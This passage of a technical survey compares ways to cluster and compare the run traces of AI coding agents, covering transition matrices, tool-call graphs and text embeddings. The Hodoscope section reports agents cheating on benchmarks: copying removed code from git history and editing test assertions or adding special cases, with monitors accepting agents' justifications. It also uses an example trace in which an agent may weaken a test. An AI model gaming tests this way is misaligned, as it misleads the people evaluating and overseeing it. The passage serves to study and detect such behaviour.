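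Some papers report the square root of the divergence, the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, which obeys the triangle inequality. *COGENT* (2026) uses the distance to compare simulated computer users with real ones over eight kinds of action, such as clicks and scrolls. The distance would be 0.87 for the swap and 0.42 for the loop, so readers need to know whether a figure is a divergence or a distance.

### Mixtures of Markov chains

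Estimating a separate transition matrix for each run gives noisy results when traces are short. A mixture of Markov chains avoids this by estimating one matrix per cluster. A *Markov chain* is a process in which the next step depends only on the current one. The mixture model assumes that K chains produced the traces and groups runs by the chain that probably produced them, so it doesn't need to compute distances between pairs of runs.

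Let w_k be the share of traces from chain k and P_k its transition matrix, with start and end symbols. The probability that chain k produces trace t is the product of its transition probabilities:

L_k(t) = Π P_k(b|a)^c_ab(t)

Fitting starts from a rough guess and alternates two updates, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation (EM):

```
1. Share out each trace among the chains:
     r_k(t) = w_k L_k(t) / Σ_j w_j L_j(t)

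2. Re-estimate each chain from its shares of the traces:
     w_k      = average of r_k(t) over all traces
     P_k(b|a) = Σ_t r_k(t) c_ab(t) / Σ_t r_k(t) n_a(t)
```

Suppose two equally common chains differ only in what follows a test. Chain A edits again with probability 0.6 and submits with probability 0.4, while chain B edits again with probability 0.1 and submits with probability 0.9. Trace 1 has one step after a test, a submission, so its share for A is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9) = 0.31. Trace 3 has three such steps, two edits and a submission, with a combined probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 under A and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under B, so its share for A is 0.94. If these were the only traces, the second update would leave A's probability of editing again at 0.60 and raise B's from 0.10 to 0.14.

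This is a sensible way to treat short traces. Trace 1 contains little evidence about looping, so the model divides it between the chains, whereas a distance between matrices would treat its single observation as a certainty. A long run, however, gets a share close to 1 for some chain even if none of them describes it well, and it has more influence on the re-estimated matrices. A transition with zero probability in a cluster's matrix rules out any trace that contains it, so one mislabelled symbol can exclude a trace from the right cluster unless the analyst smooths the matrices.

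The method uses only each run's table of transition counts. *Modelling and classifying joint trajectories of self-reported mood and pain in a large cohort study* (2022) fits it to such tables for people who repeatedly reported their mood and pain, with the reports reduced to four states. Traces 4 and 5 have the same counts, so they have the same probability under every chain and can never end up in different clusters.

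EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a poor guess. Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, therefore start from clusters found by a spectral method, which uses the main directions of variation in the data. They refine these clusters with EM when the sequences are too short for the spectral method alone. Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, also begin with a spectral step but then reassign the sequences once by likelihood. They prove a lower limit on any method's error. This limit depends on how much the chains' rows differ, with each row weighted by how often a chain visits it, so differences in rarely visited rows do little to separate the clusters.

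Their theory only covers chains that can always return to every state, which excludes coding runs that end with a submission. The number of chains must also be either chosen in advance or estimated during fitting, as in *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024). With 36 symbols, each chain has 1,260 free transition probabilities, so a small collection of runs has too little data to fit many chains.

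### Signature transitions of coding agents

Oderinwale used transitions to describe whole agents. Each of the ten agents has a signature transition, which is the one that most distinguishes it from the others. Six of these transitions are below.

| Agent | Signature transition | Times the baseline | Share of its transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARS with DeepSeek-R1 | Search, then create a file | 31.6 | 2.2% |
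| Moatless with DeepSeek-V3 | Edit, then submit | 15.7 | 6.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | Create a file, then test | 9.7 | 2.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Create a file, then test | 6.0 | 2.3% |
| Claude 4 | Read, then read | 5.0 | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | Create a file, then edit | 3.3 | 9.2% |

The highest ratios go to rare transitions, much as tf-idf favours rare bigrams. DARS's signature transition makes up only one in 45 of its transitions, while Claude 4's accounts for most of what the agent does but has a much lower ratio. A transition's share may be a better guide than its ratio to how much it would influence a clustering.

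Moatless's signature is submitting right after an edit, without running a test, as at the end of Trace 2. This pattern makes up 6.4% of its transitions. Since its runs average 13.1 steps, about three in four runs end this way if each run submits at most once. Claude 3.7 and SWE-agent-LM-32B have the same signature, which is consistent with SWE-agent-LM-32B having been trained on Claude 3.7's runs.

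The paper also measures Jensen–Shannon divergences between agents:

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 and the model trained on its runs | 0.250 |
| Models of one family, across generations | 0.518 |
| The same model in two frameworks | 0.533 |

These figures are not comparable with the 0.75 and 0.18 above. Oderinwale's formula compares shares of actions, not of transitions, and pools all of an agent's runs into one distribution before comparing. It is unclear how far the actions were merged first. Only Claude 3.5 appears in two frameworks, SWE-agent and Agentless, and byte-pair encoding reduces every Agentless run to one symbol. The divergence would be close to 1 on fully merged symbols, so 0.533 was probably computed on single or lightly merged actions.

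Pooling hides how runs vary. An agent that tests once in every run has the same pooled counts as one that tests three times in a third of its runs and never in the others. An analyst who clusters runs would want to separate the second agent's two kinds of run. Pooling also gives long runs more weight, as *COGENT* notes. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* instead computes eight features for each run and averages each feature across runs, so that every run counts equally. One feature is the *tool-switch rate*, the share of transitions that lead to a different kind of operation, which summarizes the matrix's diagonal in one number. It is 1 for Trace 1 and 0.2 for Traces 7 and 8.

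The low divergence between teacher and student is suggestive, but it comes from one pair of models. Better evidence that agents have recognisable habits comes from a classifier trained on these procedural features, which identified the right agent for 85.7% of unseen runs, against 11.1% by chance. Accuracy changed by just 0.7 percentage points when Oderinwale tested the classifier only on tasks absent from its training data, so the classifier was not relying on having seen the tasks before.

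Some of that accuracy reflects differences between frameworks rather than models. Runs from scripted frameworks were almost perfectly identifiable, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both run in SWE-agent, were the hardest to tell apart. A classifier also learns from labels, which clustering doesn't have. The models range from GPT-4 to Claude 4 and are several generations behind those of late 2026, so the particular habits observed are probably out of date, though the method may not be.

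### Graphs of tool calls

A transition matrix is a graph with symbols as points and shares as the weights on the arrows between them. Richer graphs keep information the matrix drops, such as arguments or which call supplied the data for another.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, built one to find out whether models have picked up habits from other companies' models. Each call is a node with its name, arguments and result. A *sequential edge* links a call to the next one, and a *dependency edge* links two calls if the second uses a value that the first returned. A program finds matching values, and a language model judges whether each match is real. Their action-graph similarity averages three scores:

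- **Optional tools.** A tool is mandatory for a task if every model that solved the task used it, and optional if only some did. The score is the share of optional tools that both models used or both skipped.
- **Sequence.** Three rates: how often a read follows a write, how often a read precedes a write, and how often the agent retries the same tool after an error. The score is the cosine between the two models' rates.
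- **Dependency.** The share of calls that reuse earlier results, the longest chain of dependent calls, and the share of reused results that feed several calls, again compared by cosine.

The sequence score is close to a transition matrix with only two symbols, which is too coarse for the coding traces. If searches, reads and tests all count as reads, Trace 5 gets a perfect score, like Trace 1, because a read follows its edit, even though the agent runs no test after the edit.

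Separating optional from mandatory tools is the more useful addition. Two runs of the same task can look alike because the task allows only one route, and no matrix can show that this is the reason. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reference model. When they counted all tools, the tool score rose by an average of 12.2 percentage points for three models from other companies, but did not rise for Claude Opus 4.1. However, the method needs several successful runs of the same task by different models, which operators rarely have.

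To test the measure, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs and used DeepSeek-R1 as a control. For comparison, they computed a similarity from graph edit distance, the smallest number of node and edge changes needed to turn one graph into the other.

| Similarity of the Qwen model | To its teacher, before and after | To the control, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Action-graph similarity | 0.59 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.59 |
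| Optional tools | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.41 |
| Sequence | 0.50 to 0.58 | 0.63 to 0.49 |
| Dependency | 0.73 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Graph edit distance | 0.42 to 0.65 | 0.39 to 0.59 |

Graph edit distance showed the student moving closer to both the teacher and the control, while action-graph similarity showed it moving closer only to the teacher. But the dependency score, the part of action-graph similarity that most needs a graph, also rose for both. The choice of optional tools and the order of neighbouring steps distinguished the teacher best, and neither requires dependency edges. The dependency score may be less informative because of its scaling. The longest chain is a whole number while the other two features lie between 0 and 1, so it dominates the cosine. For example, features of (0.5, 2, 0) and (0.5, 6, 0.5) have a cosine of 0.98 despite very different chain lengths. The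 comparison also covers only one student and one control.

Dependencies matter more for handling reordered calls. In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out that neighbouring calls may be unrelated, while a call may use a file from many steps earlier. Their graphs link calls through the data they produce and use, so two independent lookups give the same graph in either order. With coding agents, however, a test command usually contains nothing that the edit returned, because the edit affects the test through the files on disk. A graph built by matching values can therefore miss the link between an edit and the test that checks it, which is the link that distinguishes Trace 1 from Trace 2. Wu and colleagues have labelled 234 true dependencies in ten traces but have not yet completed an evaluation.

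Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed the graphs in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* for coding. Each node is a distinct action and its arguments, so repeating the same command returns to the same node. Each step adds an arrow, and other edges connect folders, files and blocks of code. If Trace 3's agent made three different edits and ran the same test each time, its graph has seven nodes, eight arrows between steps and two loops. These counts keep growing with each round of editing and testing, unlike the shares in a matrix.

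In 4,000 runs of SWE-agent and OpenHands with four models, the graphs for unresolved issues were consistently larger and had more backward arrows. Harder issues also produced larger graphs, so this difference doesn't show that looping causes failure. Because nodes include file names, graphs from different repositories share almost no nodes, and an analyst who clusters across tasks has to rely on measures such as graph size and the number of backward arrows.

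The same paper also writes each run as a string of phases: localisation (L), patching (P) and validation (V). The phase of a call depends on what came before. A test counts as localisation before the first patch and as validation after it, and only a change to non-test code is a patch. Applied to the example traces, assuming that all reads open ordinary code files and leaving out submission, the rules give:

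| Trace | Phases |
|---|---|
| 1 | L L P V |
| 2 | L L L P |
| 3 | L L P V P V P V |
| 4 | L L P L V L |
| 5 | L L L L P L |
| 6 | L L L L |
| 7 and 8 | L L L L L L |

Traces 1, 3 and 4 contain a validation phase and Traces 2 and 5 don't, so they can now be split by testing, which the matrix couldn't do. Trace 6 is also separated from Trace 1, though its label suggests the agent was still looking for the bug, when it may have been weakening a test. The improvement comes from symbols that carry some history rather than from the graph, and a plain transition matrix built on those symbols would also separate Traces 4 and 5.

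*Automata from Agent Traces* derives the history from the data instead. It merges an agent's traces into one automaton, a set of states with transition probabilities. The same symbol can lead to different states depending on the path so far. But the automaton, like Oderinwale's pooled distributions, describes an agent rather than a single run.

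## Text embeddings of individual steps

A *step embedding* is computed from the text of a tool call, so it can capture details that the earlier encodings lose by replacing each call with a symbol. The analyst writes the step as a string s and passes it to an embedding model, which returns a fixed-length vector ψ(s). Steps with similar text get nearby vectors.

The edits in Traces 1 and 6 might look like this as text:

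```
Trace 1:  edit src/dates.py         replace "day, month" with "month, day"
Trace 6:  edit tests/test_dates.py  replace "== 12" with "== 11"
```

The five-symbol encoding labeled both steps E. Their text differs, so embedding it gives them different vectors, and the analyst didn't have to define separate symbols for code and test files in advance.

Embeddings can also group tools that have different names but do the same job. Mao proposes writing each call as the tool's name, arguments and documentation, embedding that text and clustering the vectors with k-means. A language model would then refine the clusters by comparing pairs of calls. In Mao's example, which is an illustration and not a measured result, `web_search`, `google_search` and `bing_search` all become "information retrieval".

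The analyst also has to decide whether to include the result of the call. Results contain useful evidence, such as whether a test passed, but a long result can outweigh the action in the embedding. In one dataset that *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) analyses, an action and its result average about 11,000 characters together, while the command `git log` has seven. Gill and colleagues embed actions and results as separate vectors.

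Steps with similar text can have different purposes. An edit that corrects a test's expected value and one that makes the test accept a bug may differ by a single digit, so their vectors will probably be very close. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, notes that cosine similarities bunch at high values even for texts with unrelated meanings. A raw cosine of 0.8 may therefore mean little by itself. Tacheny corrects the similarities with an increasing function fitted to human ratings, which leaves each step's nearest neighbours unchanged.

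### The vocabulary of the repository

An agent fixing Django (a web framework) and one fixing SymPy (a mathematics library) each mention their own repository's files in most steps. Both agents read files, but the texts of those reads may share few words, so the repository can influence the embeddings more than the kind of action does.

As a rough model, suppose each step's embedding is the sum of an action vector and a repository vector, ψ(s) = a + r. Two reads in different repositories are then ‖r − r′‖ apart, and a read and an edit in the same repository are ‖a − a′‖ apart. If the first distance is usually larger, k-means will tend to group steps by repository.

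One remedy is to mask the names before embedding. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* to choose a representative subset of benchmark tasks. They replace random identifiers and repository names with placeholders, and delete boilerplate such as `execute_bash:`, which occurs 79,431 times in their logs. They also delete words that reveal the outcome, such as "passed". A person reviews the flagged words once per dataset.

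To check the masking, Ayyad and colleagues trained a classifier to predict success from the words in each run. Masking changed its accuracy little on their three datasets (from 68.9% to 65.7%, 72.8% to 76.2%, and 78.3% to 80.3%), but the classifier stopped relying on words like "scrapy_scrapy" and "pylint". The most influential words were now engineering terms such as "scope" and "hypothesis", the name of a Python testing library. The researchers deliberately keep such terms because they describe what the task requires. Masking hides which repository the agent worked on but leaves much of the subject matter. That suits their purpose, but it only partly helps an analyst who wants to compare strategies across tasks.

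### Averaging the steps

Plain k-means needs one vector per run, and runs have different numbers of steps. *Pooling* combines the step vectors into one, usually by averaging them:

v(t) = (1/m) Σ ψ(sᵢ)

The sum runs over the m steps of trace t. Reordering the steps changes neither m nor the sum, so average pooling gives the same v(t) for any order of the steps.

If each step's vector has a 1 in its tool's column and 0 everywhere else (a "one-hot" vector), the average is the earlier bag-of-tools encoding, expressed as frequencies. The sum counts how often the agent used each tool, and dividing by m turns the counts into shares.

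Traces with the same bag of tools therefore still get the same average embedding if their calls have the same text. Including results in the text can prevent this. The test in Trace 1 runs after the edit and might pass, while the test in Trace 2 runs before it and might fail. The averages then differ, but only because the order of the steps changed the text of their results.

A loop pulls the average towards the steps it repeats. If the letters stand for step vectors and every round repeats the same edit and test, k rounds give

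v = (S + R + X + k(E + T)) / (2k + 3)

which approaches (E + T)/2, the midpoint between an edit and a test. With one-hot vectors, the Euclidean distance from Trace 1 is 0.24 at three rounds and never exceeds 0.55.

A single unusual step, by contrast, has little effect on the average of a long run. Replacing one step s with s′ in a run of m steps moves the average by (ψ(s′) − ψ(s))/m. Suppose the edits in Traces 1 and 6 have vectors of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, which puts them 0.63 apart. The averages of the two five-step traces are then 0.13 apart. In runs of 65 steps, the averages would be 0.01 apart.

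The repository's vocabulary appears in nearly every step, so averaging preserves it while diluting the one edit an analyst may be looking for. In the rough model above, the average is the mean of the action parts plus all of r. Subtracting each repository's own average vector removes r but also removes any real difference in how agents work on that repository.

Ayyad and colleagues add some information about order by joining five vectors of 768 numbers each: the mean, the standard deviation, and the embeddings of the first, middle and last steps. The mean and standard deviation don't depend on order, so only the three individual steps add this information. The middle step is an edit in Trace 1 and a test in Trace 2, which separates them. Traces 4 and 5 still collide because both start with a search, have a read in the middle and end with a submission. Traces 1 and 2 would also collide again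 if each had two more reads near the start, because both would then have a read in the middle.

### Using clusters of steps as symbols

An analyst can keep the order of the steps by clustering them first and then replacing each step with its cluster number. Each run becomes a string again, so the analyst can use n-grams, edit distances and transition matrices. If edits to test files form their own cluster, Trace 6 is one substitution away from Trace 1, and the same substitution would also add 1 to the edit distance in a run of 65 steps.

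Gill and colleagues cluster the steps of each task separately and give the resulting strings of cluster labels to an n-gram classifier. All runs of a task share most of their vocabulary, so the repository can't dominate the clusters. But the strings can't be compared across tasks, because cluster 7 in one task is unrelated to cluster 7 in another.

More clusters give a larger alphabet, which preserves more detail but makes counts sparser. Two nearly identical steps on opposite sides of a cluster boundary get unrelated symbols. With HDBSCAN, the analyst must also decide how to represent the steps it labels as noise. Giving them all one symbol makes unrelated rare steps look the same, while deleting them removes rare behaviour from the data.

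*Behavior Graphs* (2026), a method for robot logs, averages the step vectors within short time windows, clusters the windows, and merges consecutive windows from the same cluster. With non-overlapping windows of two steps, Traces 1 and 2 both become (S, R), (E, T), (X), because averaging hides the order inside each window. Trace 3 becomes the same string once its three (E, T) windows merge. Traces 4 and 5 stay different because their edits and tests fall in different windows. The windows therefore hide the swap between neighbouring steps but preserve the swap across a read, whereas bigrams do the reverse.

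### Alignment and optimal transport

Two other methods compare the step vectors directly and so avoid hard boundaries. *Alignment* uses the edit-distance recurrence but sets the cost of a substitution to the distance between the two steps' vectors:

c(i, j) = ‖ψ(sᵢ) − ψ(uⱼ)‖

Replacing a code edit with a test-file edit then carries a small penalty, and replacing it with a submission carries a larger one. This removes the need to write a table of penalties by hand, as Keren and colleagues did for TASTE. Insertions and deletions still need a separate penalty, g.

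*Optimal transport* treats one trace as m piles of earth, each with a weight of 1/m, and the other as n holes, each with a capacity of 1/n. Moving earth from pile i to hole j costs c(i, j) per unit of weight. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan P that empties every pile and fills every hole:

OT(t, u) = min Σ Pᵢⱼ c(i, j)

In 2015, Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced this idea as the "word mover's distance", which compares documents by their words. Transport doesn't account for the order of steps because its formula doesn't use their positions, while alignment does because its pairs of steps can't cross.

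Transport does keep more information than the average. For any valid plan, the difference between the two averages equals Σ Pᵢⱼ(ψ(sᵢ) − ψ(uⱼ)), so the triangle inequality gives

‖v(t) − v(u)‖ ≤ OT(t, u)

The distance between two runs' average step embeddings is a quick lower bound on the transport distance between the runs, but it can be far too low. For example, a run that alternates between two very different kinds of step can have the same average as a run whose steps all lie halfway between them. The distance between their averages is then zero, and only the transport distance separates them.

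The table below assumes that calls to different tools are 0.7 apart, that the two kinds of edit are 0.2 apart, that all other calls to the same tool have identical vectors, and that g = 1.

| Pair | Average | Transport | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (swap) | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 1 and 3 (loop) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 4.00 |
| 1 and 4 (two extra reads) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 6 (test file edited) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
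| 4 and 5 (swap across a read) | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 7 and 8 (blocks exchanged) | 0 | 0 | 4.20 |

Only alignment detects that the agent in Trace 2 didn't test its edit. But it has the same weakness as unit-cost edit distance, since it places the loop much further from Trace 1 than the swap. Bunched embeddings make this worse, because if almost every substitution adds about 0.2 to the distance while an extra step adds 1, the total mostly reflects the difference in length. The analyst should therefore choose g based on the typical distance between two steps in the collection.

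Transport can partly account for order if the cost includes a penalty for moving a step to a different relative position, such as λ|i/m − j/n|. With a small λ, the distance between Traces 1 and 2 and the distance between Traces 4 and 5 are both 0.08λ to two decimal places, whereas bigrams treat the two swaps differently.

Both methods need a lot of computation. Aligning two runs of 65 steps means calculating 4,225 vector distances before the recurrence starts, and transport requires solving an optimisation problem for every pair of runs.

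### Taxi: clusters by subject and by behaviour

Some systems cluster individual steps rather than whole runs. Taxi, the log-analysis system Dar describes, embeds every step. The simplest pipeline runs k-means on these vectors, and a language model names each cluster from a small sample of its steps. New steps join the cluster with the nearest centre. Most of the production faults Dar reports were found this way.

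A more elaborate pipeline has a coding agent build a tree of clusters. Each branch can divide its steps by k-means or by regular expressions, which are text patterns that match, for example, tool names or error messages. A step that matches no pattern stays unassigned. The agent reads typical and outlying members of each cluster, splits clusters that mix several behaviours and merges near-duplicate clusters.

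Dar demonstrates Taxi on SastBench, in which agents decide whether a security scanner's warnings are real. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 worked through the same 2,737 warnings, which produced 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps. Dar organised these steps in two ways:

- **Regular expressions only.** The 29 groups describe behaviour, such as tracing data through the program, looking for protections or recovering from an error.
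- **Regular expressions, then k-means.** Patterns first divided the steps by tool, and k-means then split each tool's steps by their embeddings. The 36 groups describe what the code was about, such as SQL queries, redirects or web forms.

This is good evidence that step embeddings can group by subject instead of behaviour, although the design favours that result. Dividing by tool first removed much of the variation in behaviour, and the text of each step included the agent's reasoning about the suspected vulnerability. The subject groups were still useful. All four agents correctly judged only about a quarter of the warnings about front-end scripts and network security, but almost all of those in third-party or non-production code.

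The regular-expression groups also served as symbols. On runs held out for testing, knowing the current behaviour reduced uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, and also knowing the previous behaviour reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. Bigrams captured nearly all of the short-range order in these runs. Coding runs may need longer n-grams because they contain long streaks of reads.

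The task still affects how similar runs are when they are compared without embeddings. Dar compared runs by how often each behaviour occurred. Runs by different models on the same warning had an average cosine similarity of 0.58, while runs by the same model on different warnings averaged 0.29, only slightly above the 0.23 for unrelated runs. Some behaviours are defined partly by the kind of file involved, which probably contributes to the gap.

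Dar's experimental alternative lets the analyst state what the groups should ignore. An embedding model given only the raw text of a step can't normally take such an instruction. The alternative uses a decision model, which gives probabilities for the possible answers to a fixed question instead of writing text. The model scored 11,760 steps for local mistakes, with paths, file names and programming languages masked. Taxi then built 28 categories from the 594 highest-scoring steps and was instructed not to use the repository, language or type of vulnerability. One family of categories covers repeating a call unchanged after it had failed or already given an answer. Claude did this 2.6 times per 1,000 steps, and the other three agents did it 10.5 to 11.4 times.

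### Hodoscope: summarising before embedding

Hodoscope removes surface detail by having a language model summarize each action in two lines of about ten words each, one for what the agent did and one for why. The prompt forbids library names, file paths and function names, so a `sed` command that prints part of a Django file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file". The same action in SymPy should get almost the same summary.

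Zhong and colleagues embed the summaries and project them onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. They then estimate how densely each group of runs fills each part of the plane. With f_g for the density of group g, the score at a point p is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (average density of the other groups at p)

Actions score high when they are unusually common in one group, such as the runs of one model. A person can click on points in high-scoring areas to read the original actions. Hodoscope can also list actions for review, favouring high scores while spreading the choices across the map. t-SNE distorts distances and densities, so the scores are better used to choose which actions to read than as measurements.

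The three test collections contain over 63,000 actions. In Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a repository. Hodoscope's map showed a cluster of git commands that was especially common in MiniMax-M2.5's runs, where the agent was copying the original code from the repository's history. After the maintainers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. ImpossibleBench's tasks have no honest solution, and the map showed GPT-5 changing test assertions and adding special cases. The third collection compares iQuest-Coder with four other models on SWE-bench and contains another git-history exploit, which was already known.

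Zhong and colleagues then measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating, averaged over ten random subsamples:

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With cheaper models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, scored against the other groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
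| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Summaries helped in all three collections, but by very different amounts. Embedding the raw text was far better than reading in random order on ImpossibleBench, but no better on the iQuest runs. Comparing groups made a large difference on ImpossibleBench and almost none on the other two. On Commit0, 17.3% of the target model's actions were cheating, so reading in random order also finds a cheating action quickly, which makes the result less impressive.

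These results show that summaries help people find cheating, but not how accurate the summaries are. Zhong and colleagues tuned the prompt on 19 hand-picked actions until similar actions got similar embeddings, and they didn't report an error rate. A summariser can word the same action differently each time, or describe a failed command as a success, which the prompt warns against.

The line about motive is riskier because the model has to guess it. A sample record in the *Hodoscope* software's documentation has the summary "Update assertion to match expected output", which would fit Trace 6 whether or not its agent was cheating. In *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), Zhong and colleagues report that language models that monitor agents often accept an agent's justification for cheating. A summariser may well accept such justifications too. In Hodoscope, a person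 reads the original action before judging it, which limits the damage, but a program that clusters runs automatically has no such check.

Summaries also cost more than embeddings alone. Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 to process 11,855 actions, or roughly $3,000 per million. The cheaper models in the table would reduce that cost considerably.

### AgentDiagnose: embedding verbs and nouns

*AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduces each step further, to a few words. The toolkit, built mainly for web-browsing agents, uses a grammar parser to extract verbs and nouns from the agent's reasoning. It embeds the words or verb-noun pairs, by default with a small Qwen model, and plots them on a t-SNE map. In the paper's example, "set project" lies near "create project" and "fork project". An analyst investigating failures with GitLab projects can select that area and open the runs those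 pairs came from.

Keeping only the verbs and nouns from what an agent writes about its plans removes most file names and formatting without a summariser. However, the remaining words describe the agent's plans instead of its tool calls, so an agent that writes "verify the fix" and then weakens a test would appear on the map under "verify fix". This filtering can also drop a "not", which reverses the meaning.

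Ou and colleagues don't test whether the map groups behaviour correctly. In a separate part of the toolkit, a language model scores qualities such as planning and self-checking, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with human ratings on 30 runs. A small model trained on 6,000 examples selected using these scores succeeded on 8.7% of web tasks, compared with 7.8% when trained on all 46,000.

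## Text embeddings of whole transcripts and summaries

An analyst can also represent each run as a single vector instead of representing its steps separately. Passing the whole transcript to an embedding model (*encoder*) requires no prompt, but most runs are too long for the model. Having a language model summarise the run and embedding the summary solves the length problem, but the summary prompt then strongly affects which runs are clustered together.

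### Fitting a long run into one vector

An encoder accepts a limited number of tokens, called its window. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) tested two encoders with 8,192-token windows. A window of that size holds about 8% of a 100,000-token run and less than 2% of a 500,000-token run. Both lengths are common among the runs that Gill and colleagues describe.

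*Truncation* keeps the first 8,192 tokens and drops the rest. In a 65-step run of 100,000 tokens, that would cover about five steps if all steps were the same length, but it usually covers fewer because the transcript opens with the agent's instructions and the task. Two runs of the same task then look nearly identical whatever the agents did later. Truncation can be harmless for other kinds of text. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) compared an encoder limited to 512 tokens with a long-window one on news articles and got very similar results. Coding runs differ from news articles, which put the main facts first, because the last test and the submission usually come at the end.

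Failures also often appear at the end, like the untested edit in Trace 2. Keeping the last 8,192 tokens instead would preserve this evidence but lose the search and the early edits. It could also reveal the outcome too directly. Before clustering the steps of runs on AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated medical consultations, Gill and colleagues dropped each run's final step because it contains the diagnosis that the benchmark grades.

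*Chunking* splits the transcript into pieces that fit the window, embeds each piece and averages the vectors. A run of 100,000 tokens gives twelve full chunks and a last one of 1,696 tokens. That last chunk, which holds the run's ending, makes up 7.7% of the average if every chunk counts equally, but only 1.7% if chunks are weighted by length. Averaging also ignores the order of the chunks, just as it ignores the order of separate steps.

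Long-context encoders reduce the number of chunks, but a window of 32,000 tokens holds only about a third of a 100,000-token run. Even when a text fits the window, the vector may reflect some parts of it more than others.

### Position in the text

Several studies have found that encoders give too much weight to the beginning of a text. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless placeholder text into essays, reviews, medical papers and Reddit posts. In models that use rotary position encoding, a common way to mark each token's position, adding 20% to the text's length lowered the cosine similarity with the original to 0.819 when the insertion was at the beginning, but only to 0.968 when it was at the end. In models that use ALiBi instead, the similarity barely fell (to 0.981 and 0.999). The first sentence still tended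 to get more weight after the researchers shuffled the sentences, so the bias doesn't come from writers putting important things first. They suspect it comes from training, where truncation removes the ends of long texts.

Schuhmacher and colleagues found the same bias in longer documents. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles in every possible order and measured how similar each article's vector was to the whole document's vector. The first article was always the best represented, and the second and third usually lost the most. The effect was weaker in English and Chinese than in the other languages.

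How well an embedding captures the end of a text also depends on the encoder. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tested retrieval of web passages of 500 to 1,024 words, using questions about their beginning, middle or end. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 86.1 on questions about the beginning and 82.1 on questions about the end. The corresponding scores were 88.2 and 79.0 for stella_en_400M_v5, and 87.4 and 88.1 for NV-embed-v2.

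All of these results come from ordinary documents, so the numbers may differ for agent logs. If the same bias exists in agent logs, it would do more harm there, because the favoured part is often boilerplate that every run shares. Deleting the agent's instructions and the task description before embedding takes little effort and is probably worthwhile.

### Order, negation and repetition

The most relevant evidence on order is *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025), which used actual agent runs. It found that encoders that average their token vectors gave nearly indistinguishable embeddings to different procedures with similar vocabulary. Such an encoder can't reliably distinguish taking an apple and then heating it from the same steps in reverse. On tasks of medium complexity, embedding only the actions worked better than also embedding descriptions of the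 environment's state, and it used far fewer tokens.

Other studies suggest that encoders are more sensitive to order. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026), shuffling all of a text's words lowered the cosine similarity with the original to 0.729 for T5 and 0.724 for BERT. *ReverseEOL* (2026) found that reversing or shuffling a text changes its embeddings from large language models enough that combining the original and altered versions improves benchmark scores.

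These results are compatible with the agent study, because shuffling words destroys phrases, while swapping two tool calls leaves the text of each call intact. When the T5 and BERT experiment shuffled blocks of eight words instead of single words, the cosines were still 0.906 and 0.890. A tool call and its result are usually much longer than eight words, so the swap between Traces 1 and 2 would probably move a transcript's vector even less.

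Text embeddings also handle negation poorly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives one example, a long sentence about funding that "may" be available. The original had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that changed "may" to "may very well", but 0.98 with a negated version. More systematically, *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that embedding models erred in 29.17% of cases where a sentence's polarity was reversed. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports the same weakness in models that embed both text and audio. One of them placed a negated query at least as close to the original as a paraphrase.

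None of these tests used agent logs, but the problem looks hard to avoid in such logs, because "all tests pass" and "not all tests pass" differ by only one word in a transcript that may contain tens of thousands.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of documents built from Wikipedia text for 250 questions. Both documents in each pair contained the answer, but the encoders gave higher scores to the one that repeated the name in the question. The encoders are older ones, and a score between a question and a document isn't a distance between two runs. Still, an agent that goes through an edit-test loop three times also repeats the same file and function names, which may pull the run's vector towards the subject of that file. If the file handles dates, for example, the vector would reflect the loop as more text about dates instead of more rounds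 of testing.

### Why runs group by subject

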